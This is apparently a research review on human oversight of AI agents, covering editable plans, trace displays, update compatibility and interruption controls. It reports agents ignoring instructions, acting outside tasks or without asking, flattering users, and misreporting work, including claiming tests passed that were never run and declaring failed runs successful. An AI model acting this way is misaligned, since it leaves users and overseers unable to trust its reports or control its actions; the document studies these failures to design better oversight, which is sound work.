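When people talk, they keep checking that they have understood each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this process grounding. It produces common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both sides take as shared. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to agents, but they use it only to mean working agreement and don't claim that agents understand things as people do. They list twelve challenges in communication between users and agents. Three concern what the user has to convey (the goal, preferences, and what to do differently next time), five concern what the agent has to convey, and four, such as choosing the right level of detail, affect communication in both directions.

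The simplest way to build common ground is to ask. If a user wants the top papers by "Peter Clark" and several researchers have that name, the agent can ask which one the user means. It can also infer the most likely one from context, by choosing the Peter Clark in the user's own field or the one the user has cited before. Asking takes up the user's time, but the user may not notice a wrong guess. By Horvitz's reasoning, the agent can guess about a reading list but should ask before sending money to one of two people with the same name.

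Too many questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that asks about tone, length and recipients every time, even though the user has already explained what they want. Remembering the answers solves this, but the agent may remember something wrong or out of date. One remedy is to show people what the agent has inferred about them. ChatGPT, for instance, lets users read and delete the facts it has remembered.

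Asking questions can resolve only the doubts an agent has. The agent that planned a holiday had no doubt about the purpose of the trip, so it didn't ask about it. To catch that kind of error, the person needs to see the agent's interpretation before it acts, in a form such as a written plan or a checklist of the requirements and assumptions the agent is working from.

### Plans that both sides can read and edit

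In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested editable plans with a pair of robot arms at a kitchen table. The user types a request, such as putting everything on the table into a box. GPT-5.1 turns the request into steps like "pick" and "pour", and each step opens to show smaller ones, such as moving the gripper to a certain point and closing it. The user can reorder the steps, change the numbers in them or reword the request, and can watch the result in a simulation before the real arms move.

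Thirty-five participants each did one task three times, with a different version of the interface each time. One version showed the full plan and let them edit it, another showed only the main steps and allowed no editing, and the third showed no plan. In all three, participants could reword their request and run the simulation. On average, they rated their control over the robot at 3.50 with the editable plan and 3.15 with no plan, and the robot's transparency at 4.77 and 4.34. Both differences were statistically significant.

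With the plan, one participant found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it in words. Another used the plan's steps to see where the system had misunderstood the request. People also revised their plans more often with the editable version, an average of 6.9 times compared with 3.7 with no plan.

The view-only version did not differ significantly from the editable version or the third version in perceived control or transparency. This weakens the evidence for Schroder and colleagues' conclusion that people need to be able both to see and to edit the plan. The view-only version also hid the smaller steps, so the study can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of seeing more detail.

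Scores on a standard workload questionnaire were higher with the editable plan (37.9) than with the view-only one (29.9). The difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks, where several people found the extra controls unnecessary. The versions did not differ significantly in usability or in how much of the task people completed.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) measured how accurately people judged whether a plan would work, which is different from whether they felt in control. Their 248 participants supervised an agent on six simulated errands, including paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking flights. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out. About half the participants could add, delete, reword and split the plan's steps, while the rest had to accept the plan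 as it was. The researchers also varied whether people could correct each action during execution, which gave four groups.

Three of the original plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that met the researchers' highest standard or distrusted one that did not. On average, 50 or 51 percent of answers were calibrated in each of the four groups. Someone who trusted every original plan without reading it would have scored 50 percent, and the detailed results suggest that many people came close to doing so. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 81 to 97 percent trusted each sound plan, and 3 to 21 percent distrusted each flawed one.

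Editing improved one flawed plan and made several others worse. The flawed plan was for a task to buy euros and sell dollars, and it put both transactions into one step. A person can easily understand such a step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The task always failed when people could not edit the plan, and succeeded 10 to 13 percent of the time when they could. Editing made all three sound plans worse on average. On the alarm task, the success rate was 95 and 89 percent in the two groups that could not edit, and 75 and 82 percent in the two that could.

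The currency plan shows that a person and an agent can interpret the same text differently. In a tutorial, He and colleagues had explained that each step should contain only one action, but most participants did not apply this rule. An interface could mark any step that contains two actions and offer to split it.

A weakness of this measure of trust is that it depends on the quality of the plan and not on what happened afterwards. On the credit card task, the agent working alone got the right result 78 percent of the time despite its flawed plan, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. On a task to plan a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent working alone tended to choose the wrong itinerary and succeeded only 6 percent of the time. He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the completed execution, and compared the answers with the actual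 results. Between 64 and 66 percent of answers were calibrated, again with almost no difference between the groups. The conclusion that involvement did not improve people's trust therefore does not depend on the first measure.

The two studies are consistent, because people can feel that they understand and control an agent while judging its plans poorly. In both studies, the extra involvement increased workload without reliably improving overall results. Schroder and colleagues' participants could watch a simulated cup miss the box, while He and colleagues' participants had to judge a plan from its wording. A preview may make errors easier to spot, but SHRIMP did not test whether people trusted good plans more than bad ones, so this remains a guess. Newer models should write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but this also gives people less reason to look for errors.

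Designers can most safely assume that an editable plan is a good way for people to express what they want, especially when it is hard to put into words. A person's approval of the plan is weak evidence that it will work. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) also argue, on theoretical grounds, in *Alignment-Process-Outcome* that partners who agree closely can settle too early on a mediocre solution. They suggest that an agent should sometimes slow down an important decision instead of deferring to the person.

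### What mismatch looks like in use

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints. They collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, several of them devoted to coding tools. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect or want. They sorted these accounts into 23 categories.

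Nine of the categories correspond to the things that have to match. The grouping in the table's first column differs from that of Mittal and colleagues.

| Mismatch over | What the agent did | Share of accounts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and plan | Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0 |
| Goal and plan | Departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5 |
| Goal and plan | Planned work nobody had asked for | 1.8 |
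| Division of work | Acted outside the task | 7.5 |
| Division of work | Took a serious step without asking | 4.2 |
| Division of work | Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2 |
| Situation | Misstated what was in the files or system | 3.2 |
| Situation | Kept to a plan after events had overtaken it | 0.5 |
| Abilities | Misstated which tools it had | 3.1 |

Together these make up 46 percent of the accounts. The largest single category, which is not among them, was agents that kept running without making progress, at 15.4 percent. Departures from a plan are especially awkward for plan-based interfaces. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint that, after the user approved a plan, the agent did something else without saying so. An agent with a Gmail connection told another user that it could not send email.

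Not every failure in the table is a misunderstanding. An agent may represent an instruction correctly and still not follow it, and rewording the instruction won't necessarily help. The percentages show how often people post about each kind of failure, which is a poor guide to how often it happens. Mittal and colleagues checked this by surveying 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The rankings of failures on Reddit and in the survey had almost no correlation. Excessive flattery, for example, made up 1.3 percent of the Reddit accounts, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it in the survey had experienced it.

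The survey also asked how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People generally expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories), though these opinions don't show what they would catch in practice. They rated unnecessary questions at about 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness and the bypassing of security controls at about 4.2, which suggests that an agent should err towards asking when a step has serious consequences.

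When users described what they would change after a failure, they most often said they would give the agent better instructions. This may work better than it used to, since the share of accounts about ignored instructions, abandoned plans and similar failures fell from 31 to 21 percent over 18 months. But part of that fall may reflect growth in other complaints, particularly about agents that waste time and money.

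### When an update breaks expectations

A person who has worked with an agent for months knows roughly when to check its work, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed, in systems that gave a single recommendation for a person to accept or reject. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is 95 percent accurate, and the doctor learns that it can be trusted on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts the software on these patients, she is now more likely to make a wrong decision about some of them.

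Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score to measure how far an update preserves what worked before:

C = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the old model gets 80 cases out of 100 right. The new one gets 72 of those 80 right, plus 18 of the 20 that the old one got wrong, for a total of 90. Its compatibility score is 72/80 = 0.90. Accuracy has risen by ten points, but the new model makes eight errors that the old one did not. If it had got all 80 right and only five of the other 20, its accuracy would be 85 percent and its compatibility would be perfect.

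The score counts all cases equally, so it can be high even when a change is dangerous. In the hospital example, the new software is wrong about only two patients in 100, so the score is at least 93/95, or about 0.98. The change is still dangerous if both patients belong to the group the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues give a second definition that counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the system, but developers seldom know which cases those are. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) addressed this problem by fitting updates to individual users.

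Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates do harm, using a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer computed, with no risk and no reward. Marvin began at 80 percent accuracy and, for most groups, improved to 85 percent halfway through the 150 rounds. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it introduced a new kind of error, they did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

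Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. The researchers trained classifiers to make predictions about crime, credit and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were more accurate, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, with little loss of accuracy at first but more as compatibility rose further.

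The formula does not transfer directly to agents, which take many actions and can often complete a task correctly in several ways, but the same underlying problem arises. If an agent has always asked before spending money, its user will stop watching for payments. An update that makes it ask less often may let it finish more tasks but make the user's habit unsafe. Users' expectations can also prove wrong without an update. In Schroder and colleagues' study, six participants reported that similar requests to the same robot produced different plans, and one could not understand why a request that had worked in the first trial failed in the next two.

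### Can shared understanding be measured directly?

Most studies infer shared understanding from whether a task succeeds or from what people say about it. In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it separately, with a task based on the party game Wavelength. A player places a word such as "beach" on a scale between two opposites, such as "calm" and "crowded". The researchers gave such questions to 241 people and to 200 simulated characters, which were language models given invented life stories. No participants communicated with each other or learned how others had answered.

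The Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) is one minus the average distance between a person's and a character's placements on scales from 0 to 1. If the person puts "beach" at 0.3 and the character puts it at 0.5, they score 0.8 on that question. The main analysis used six questions. People averaged 0.667 with the character whose personality profile was closest to their own and 0.651 with characters in general, a statistically reliable but small difference. Richer information about personality, decision-making style and confidence explained about 19 percent of the variation in scores.

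The absolute score is less impressive than it looks, because two players who placed every pointer at random, with all positions equally likely, would be one third apart on average and would also score 0.667. The comparison between close and random matches is still valid, since it uses the placements that people and characters actually made, but it supports only the modest claim that similar profiles go with slightly more similar judgments.

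TUX also measures resemblance, which is only part of what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for. Two strangers can place "beach" at the same point without knowing anything about each other, while a good assistant may predict that its user will find a large party tiring even if its own profile would lead it to stay and meet people. The human players had to guess where a like-minded person would put the pointer, but the characters answered for themselves, so their tasks differed slightly. The index does not cover a shared task, the division of work or knowledge of the other's limits. A traveller could not tell from a high score whether an agent knows that the trip is for business, or that it must ask before using a personal card.

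## Showing what the agent did: logs, summaries and stated reasons

After an agent buys two museum tickets for Saturday, the interface might show the buyer a one-line confirmation or a log of 60 clicks. The confirmation may omit an important detail that may be hard to find in the log. To find out what else an interface could show, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025. Their list includes marks on the screen where the agent is acting, descriptions of its actions, its reasoning, its uncertainty, a preview of the next step, the overall plan, and whether it is running, waiting or finished.

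### Three levels of transparency

A common way to organise this information comes from research for the US Army. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, wanted to help people supervise agents such as unmanned vehicles. They started from a theory of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. Their model has three levels of information about an agent:

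1. What it is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Why: its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account.
3. What it expects: the predicted result, the chance of success and any uncertainty about the prediction.

The table applies the levels to the museum booking.

| Information | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Open the museum's site, pick Saturday, buy two adult tickets | 1 |
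| Actions | Selected Saturday, then the 2 p.m. entry | 1 |
| Reasons | Chose 2 p.m. because noon was sold out | 2 |
| Expected outcome | The tickets should arrive by email within an hour | 3 |
| Uncertainty | The tickets may not cover the special exhibition | 3 |
| Evidence | A picture of the museum's confirmation page | None |

The model has no separate level for evidence because it is mainly for people who supervise an agent while it works. Someone who comes back to a finished task also needs a way to check that the agent did what it reports.

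Chen and colleagues thought an interface could sometimes leave out some of the three levels. An operator with little time, for example, may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They expected more information to increase workload unless designers presented it well. They also expected transparency to make people trust an agent less if it is unreliable.

An early paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), reported that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. The operators also found transparent agents more trustworthy.

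Evidence on AI assistance in general has been less favourable. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Those experiments predate current agents, and the average doesn't isolate the effect of transparency, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites the meta-analysis as a warning. More recent findings on explanations are mixed. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites one study in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive, and another in which people rated a system more highly but performed no better with it.

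### Before, during or after

The same information can be useful at one moment and distracting at another. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes a trade-off at each stage of a run. Explanations before the run can help people plan but may overload them. Explanations during the run can help people intervene but divide their attention. Explanations afterwards help establish who is accountable but come too late to prevent harm.

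Liang and colleagues saw some of these problems when they asked 14 people to design an agent for a coffee chain's website and then try it. One participant had the agent show as much as possible about each action and found this produced "way too much text". Another had it show only each action's name. When this participant asked for drinks with oat milk, the agent opened the menu categories one at a time, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was following a sensible strategy.

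Liang and colleagues concluded that reasons help people more after a run than during it. One participant found the agent's reasoning useful once it had made a decision, but while it was running could not tell whether it was still thinking, had chosen a drink or was waiting for the page to load. This conclusion comes from comments in a small design study, not from a measured comparison. It suggests that a short status line, such as "waiting for the page", may be more useful during a run than a paragraph of reasoning, which can wait until the person wants to know why the agent made its choice.

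Information can also go out of date during a run. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that theories of shared awareness assume fairly stable behaviour, whereas an agent may revise its plan as it goes. They argue that people can share an agent's view of a situation and still lose effective oversight of the agent. For example, if the agent finds the official site down, it may start entering card details on a reseller's page while a buyer who has read the museum plan still feels well informed.

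### What people miss in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of whether people can find errors in an agent's trace. They used Magentic-UI, a web agent whose interface also lets people change the plan and take over the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2. Magentic-UI showed its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Even so, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

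The most common error, made in six attempts, was estimating the youth price when the agent could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed this, one because they were watching at the right moment and the other because Magentic-UI prompted them.

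Nine of the 12 participants found parts of the full trace too long, repetitive or poorly organised. Many looked mainly at the final answer and checked further only if something seemed odd, and some didn't check even then. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The log could also be wrong. In a task to order a pizza, one participant added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. The participant needed to look at the basket to find this mistake, because reading the log more carefully would not have revealed it.

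Some results were hard to classify as right or wrong. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". Others changed their goals after seeing what was available. People will still need to review this kind of result even when models improve, because they may not decide what they want until they see the results.

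### Why a reasonable process can mislead

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification design left out most of the process. It listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

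Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge finished runs. Two of the three answers for each design were wrong. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 |

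People did best with the specification but also took longest, partly because they went back to the full trace more often. Each design scored only three answers above the next, and each had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks. The researchers also sometimes accepted "insufficient information" as correct. These results are a reason to test the specification further, but they don't establish the ranking.

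Six participants explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a good process and a bad one can look the same in outline. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent finding the pass price, finding the ticket prices, multiplying by four and subtracting. It would show the same steps whether the agent had read the youth price or guessed it.

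Suppose that the process looks reasonable in 95 percent of runs with a right answer and in 90 percent of runs with a wrong one. If half of all answers are right, the chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

Someone who has followed every box in the flowchart may feel much more confident in the answer, but the chance that it is right has risen only from 50 to 51 percent. A more useful display would show something that usually differs between right and wrong answers, such as the page where the agent found the youth price.

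Evidence can mislead in the same way if it covers only what the person thinks to check. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A list of assumptions can supply criteria the person would not have thought of. It also lets people correct the agent on facts that only they know. The agent doesn't know where the family lives, for example, but they can easily check the line "assumed you are not a Washington resident".

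Such assumptions are often missing from a trace because a trace lists actions, and the agent may have made the assumption by doing nothing. On the aquarium's website, residents have to tick a box to get the resident price, and the agent consistently left it unticked. At the Seattle Children's Museum, where one page displays all the prices, it consistently assumed that the user was a resident. In both cases, it had no information about where the user lived.

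The specification could also show that the agent had failed to find something. One participant ranked it first for this reason and felt that the other two designs conveyed unwarranted confidence in the results.

### Faster checking and false confidence

The third study tested a version that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs by GPT-5, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original Magentic-UI display. Half of GPT-5's answers in each set were wrong.

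Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Original display | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error (seconds) | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Time for all answers (seconds) | 233 | 221 | −0.29 |
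| Correct judgments (%) | 73 | 77 | 0.18 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

People who caught errors did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more of them. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected two right answers with the original interface and none with the new one.

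The confidence results are more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new interface, the figures were 4.82 and 4.71, so people's doubt was no longer a useful sign of a possible error.

All these estimates are uncertain because the study was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved in catching errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved time. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference in accuracy that would appear among people with less time to check.

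The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's trace, and gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it had not. One participant complained that a tick made the system look "100% confident". A safer checklist would tick only requirements confirmed by something other than the agent, and would present assumptions as questions for the person to answer. Several participants wanted to correct the assumptions and have the agent redo the work.

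### Showing how the steps connect

In the spreadsheet study described earlier, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, participants found it easier to check an agent's work when they could see it step by step with explanations. But the explanations often gave them too little information to judge the agent's choices, and three participants wanted to ask follow-up questions. The display highlighted the changed cells but did not show how the agent had calculated the new values or what else depended on them. In the household budget, a user would see that B7 had changed to 1,350 but not whether the annual total included the new rent.

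In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Trace2Flow, which turns the log of a finished agent run into a graph. Each box represents an operation, and the lines show where its output goes next. People can open a box to see the operation's inputs and outputs, change its settings and run it again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed replays of finished runs, each containing an error, and judged whether the agent had completed the task correctly. In some sessions they had a chat window showing the agent's progress and final output, and in others they could also open the graph.

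| Error in the run | Caught with chat only | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Did not copy non-fiction books to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

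The graph helped most with the articles and the books, where the errors were visible in its structure. In both cases the agent had followed its instructions, and the mistake was in the prompt. One participant noticed that the graph had branches for the first two sheets but none for the third. The graph helped less with the CV because the error was in the location itself, and the box for checking the location looked normal.

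The flowchart in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study performed poorly, but that study made a different comparison. Its participants always had the full trace, while Wu and colleagues' participants had no detailed record without the graph. Trace2Flow also shows the data that passes between steps, and two of its four test errors were mistakes in how the steps connected. A graph can reveal a missing or misplaced step, but is much less useful when every step is in place and one contains a wrong fact.

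Every run was wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The graph may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good runs from bad. Some evidence suggests it did improve their understanding. Participants recalled 94 percent of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78 percent without it, and they correctly answered 82 percent of questions about the process with the graph and 57 percent without it.

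Success also varied with how people used the information. Those who looked only at the output caught the error in one of ten sessions. Those who looked at both the output and the graph, but did not compare them, caught it in four of eight. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the output, caught it in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may simply have been more likely to compare. An interface can still make comparison easier by placing each part of the request beside the result meant to satisfy it.

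*ReTrace* (2025) also suggests that organising a record changes how people read it. Participants searched a model's raw reasoning for the answer, but when they had a structured visual version, they looked at the model's strategies, redundant steps and points of uncertainty. Looking at these is a better way to review reasoning if the text fairly describes how the model worked, but an agent's displayed reasoning may not match what drove its actions.

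### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people read only the agent's closing message, without looking at a graph or a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. The software around the agent records the log automatically, so the log can be used to check what the agent writes.

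They measured how much a report leaves out as:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to / all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906, which means that reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission follows from the counting method, which matched each claim in a report to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so the claims could cover at most 7 percent of the actions. A report that accurately stated "I renamed the function in all 40 files" would get credit for one edit.

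Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone. The reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure penalises short reports too. If the model correctly listed four actions from a log of 59, it would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. These figures show that a person who reads only the report learns little about how the agent worked. The reports may still have been good, because a good summary should leave out most of the log.

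The kind of information a report leaves out matters more than the amount. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported creating a request to merge code, but the log contained no such action. A developer would want to rely on both of these results. About a third of all claims described an outcome like these rather than an action, and such claims are the hardest to check from a list of actions.

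The rate of unsupported claims is hard to estimate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to look for evidence in the log when simple text matching failed, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model found support for 66 of the claims, while the human coder found support for only 36. They therefore treated the model's overall estimate, that 35 percent of claims lacked support, as probably too low and drew no other conclusions from it. The 99 claims can't provide an overall rate either, because they came from the cases that were harder to match. The check shows that asking a second model to verify an agent's report can add false reassurance.

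The researchers also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan when the agent has done something else. Let R, P and L be the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log. C(R, P) is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the plan, and C(R, L) is the share that appears in the log. Their index is:

drift = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports all three steps, all of them appear in the plan but only two thirds appear in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If it reports only reading and editing, both steps appear in the plan and the log, so the index is zero.

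The median index across sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, but part of this relationship is built into the formula. When the log contains every planned step in order, a report cannot fit the plan better than it fits the log, so the index can be positive only when an agent departs from its plan. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears, although the example of the tests that never ran shows that an agent can report a result it did not obtain.

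Agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. Those that departed further from their plans were no more likely to have their code corrected later, so a departure is not in itself a sign of failure. A developer needs to know that the plan changed, but may well approve of the change.

### When failed runs end with a claim of success

Agents that operate desktop programs have a similar problem. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) examined how an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-plus ended its runs on 361 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 290, which was better than the human reference score. The other 71 runs counted as failures because they scored below 0.99, though some had completed part of the task. The agent ended 64 of these by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last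 one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

The agent's claims of success were right 80.7 percent of the time, but it succeeded on 80.3 percent of all tasks, so a person who read a claim learned almost nothing about whether that run had worked. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 32.1 percent of the tasks. Its claims of success were more informative, although most were false, because they were right 44.9 percent of the time.

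Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception. In several failed runs, the agent wrote about its difficulties while working but didn't mention them at the end. In one, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later declared the task done. Phrases about changing approach or about something not working appeared in 83 percent of failed runs and 45 percent of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times longer, which accounts for part of the difference.

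CURA uses signs like these to warn people during a run, without relying on the agent's final claim. At each step t, it combines measures such as the amount of text the agent has written, recent phrases about changing approach, and how often the agent returns to the same screen into a risk score, S. It then updates a running total, W:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

One odd step has little effect because the total falls when later steps look normal. Several odd steps in a row push the total over a threshold and set off an alarm. Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using successful runs, so that no more than about one in ten would cause a false alarm. With this threshold, CURA caught 42 percent of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6 percent of successful runs.

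CURA raised no alarm for more than half the failures. It is weak at detecting runs that fail quickly and without obvious signs, and it can't correct an agent's false beliefs. An agent that confidently estimated the aquarium's youth price might never behave oddly enough to trigger an alarm. After a run ended, the total amount of text the agent had written predicted failure about as well as the combined measures did. Even a note that a run was unusually long could therefore give the person information missing from the agent's report.

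The log can also improve the report. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes turning the log into a step-by-step account and a short narrative for ordinary users, tied to the recorded steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the claim when there is no such action. The developer would then see, next to "All tests pass", either a link to the test results or a note that the agent had not run any tests.

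## Steering an agent while it works: interruption, takeover and undo

Someone who sees the museum agent booking tickets for the wrong Saturday can stop it, tell it the right date, click the right date themselves, or let it finish and try to cancel the tickets. Each of these works only if the person notices the mistake, knows what should happen instead, and can still prevent or reverse the effect. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argues that people can intervene meaningfully only when they know enough, see enough and control enough to act before a small deviation becomes a serious failure.

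### A run in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the web agent from the aquarium study, has most of these controls in one place. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work. The left half of the task view shows the agent's updates as text, and the right half shows the browser it is using. A component called the Orchestrator tracks the plan and gives each step to a specialised agent, such as one that browses or one that writes code. It treats the employee as another member of the team, so it can give them steps too.

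The employee first corrects the plan, for instance by supplying the right booking link, and accepts it. Once the run begins, an animation in the browser previews the agent's clicks. The employee can pause the agent at any point and type a correction, and the agent resumes when it receives the message. They can also take over immediately by using the browser. They then see a request to tell the agent about anything they change. In the example, the employee picks a different seat and then lets the agent continue.

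The agent can also interrupt the employee. It may need them to enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It is instructed to try everything else before asking for help. If the plan stops working, perhaps because the shuttle is full, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the employee to approve it. It also asks for approval before some actions that may be irreversible. When the run ends, the employee can review the agent's actions or ask follow-up questions. They can have several runs going at once, with a red dot marking those that need attention.

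### What each control requires

| Control | When the person must notice | What the person must know | What the control leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Before the harmful step | Only that something looks wrong | All earlier steps |
| Redirect | Before the harmful step | What to ask for instead | Earlier steps, unless the agent can reverse them |
| Take over | Before the harmful step, or soon enough to repair it | How to do the step by hand | Anything the person can't reverse by hand |
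| Hand back | Before the agent overwrites the person's work | What changed, and how widely the change applies | Mistakes the person made while in control |
| Roll back | While a good earlier state still exists | Which earlier state was good | Effects outside the saved state |

Pausing is the easiest control to use, because people need only a vague suspicion that something is wrong. With the other controls, people must find and define the problem before they can correct it, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out.

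Redirecting an agent is harder when it has already acted on the old request. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, covers users who interrupt to add to, revise or retract a request. The museum buyer might ask for a third ticket, switch from Saturday to Sunday, or decide against the special exhibition. Adding a third ticket leaves the earlier work intact, but if the agent has already paid for Saturday, switching to Sunday means someone must also get rid of the Saturday tickets.

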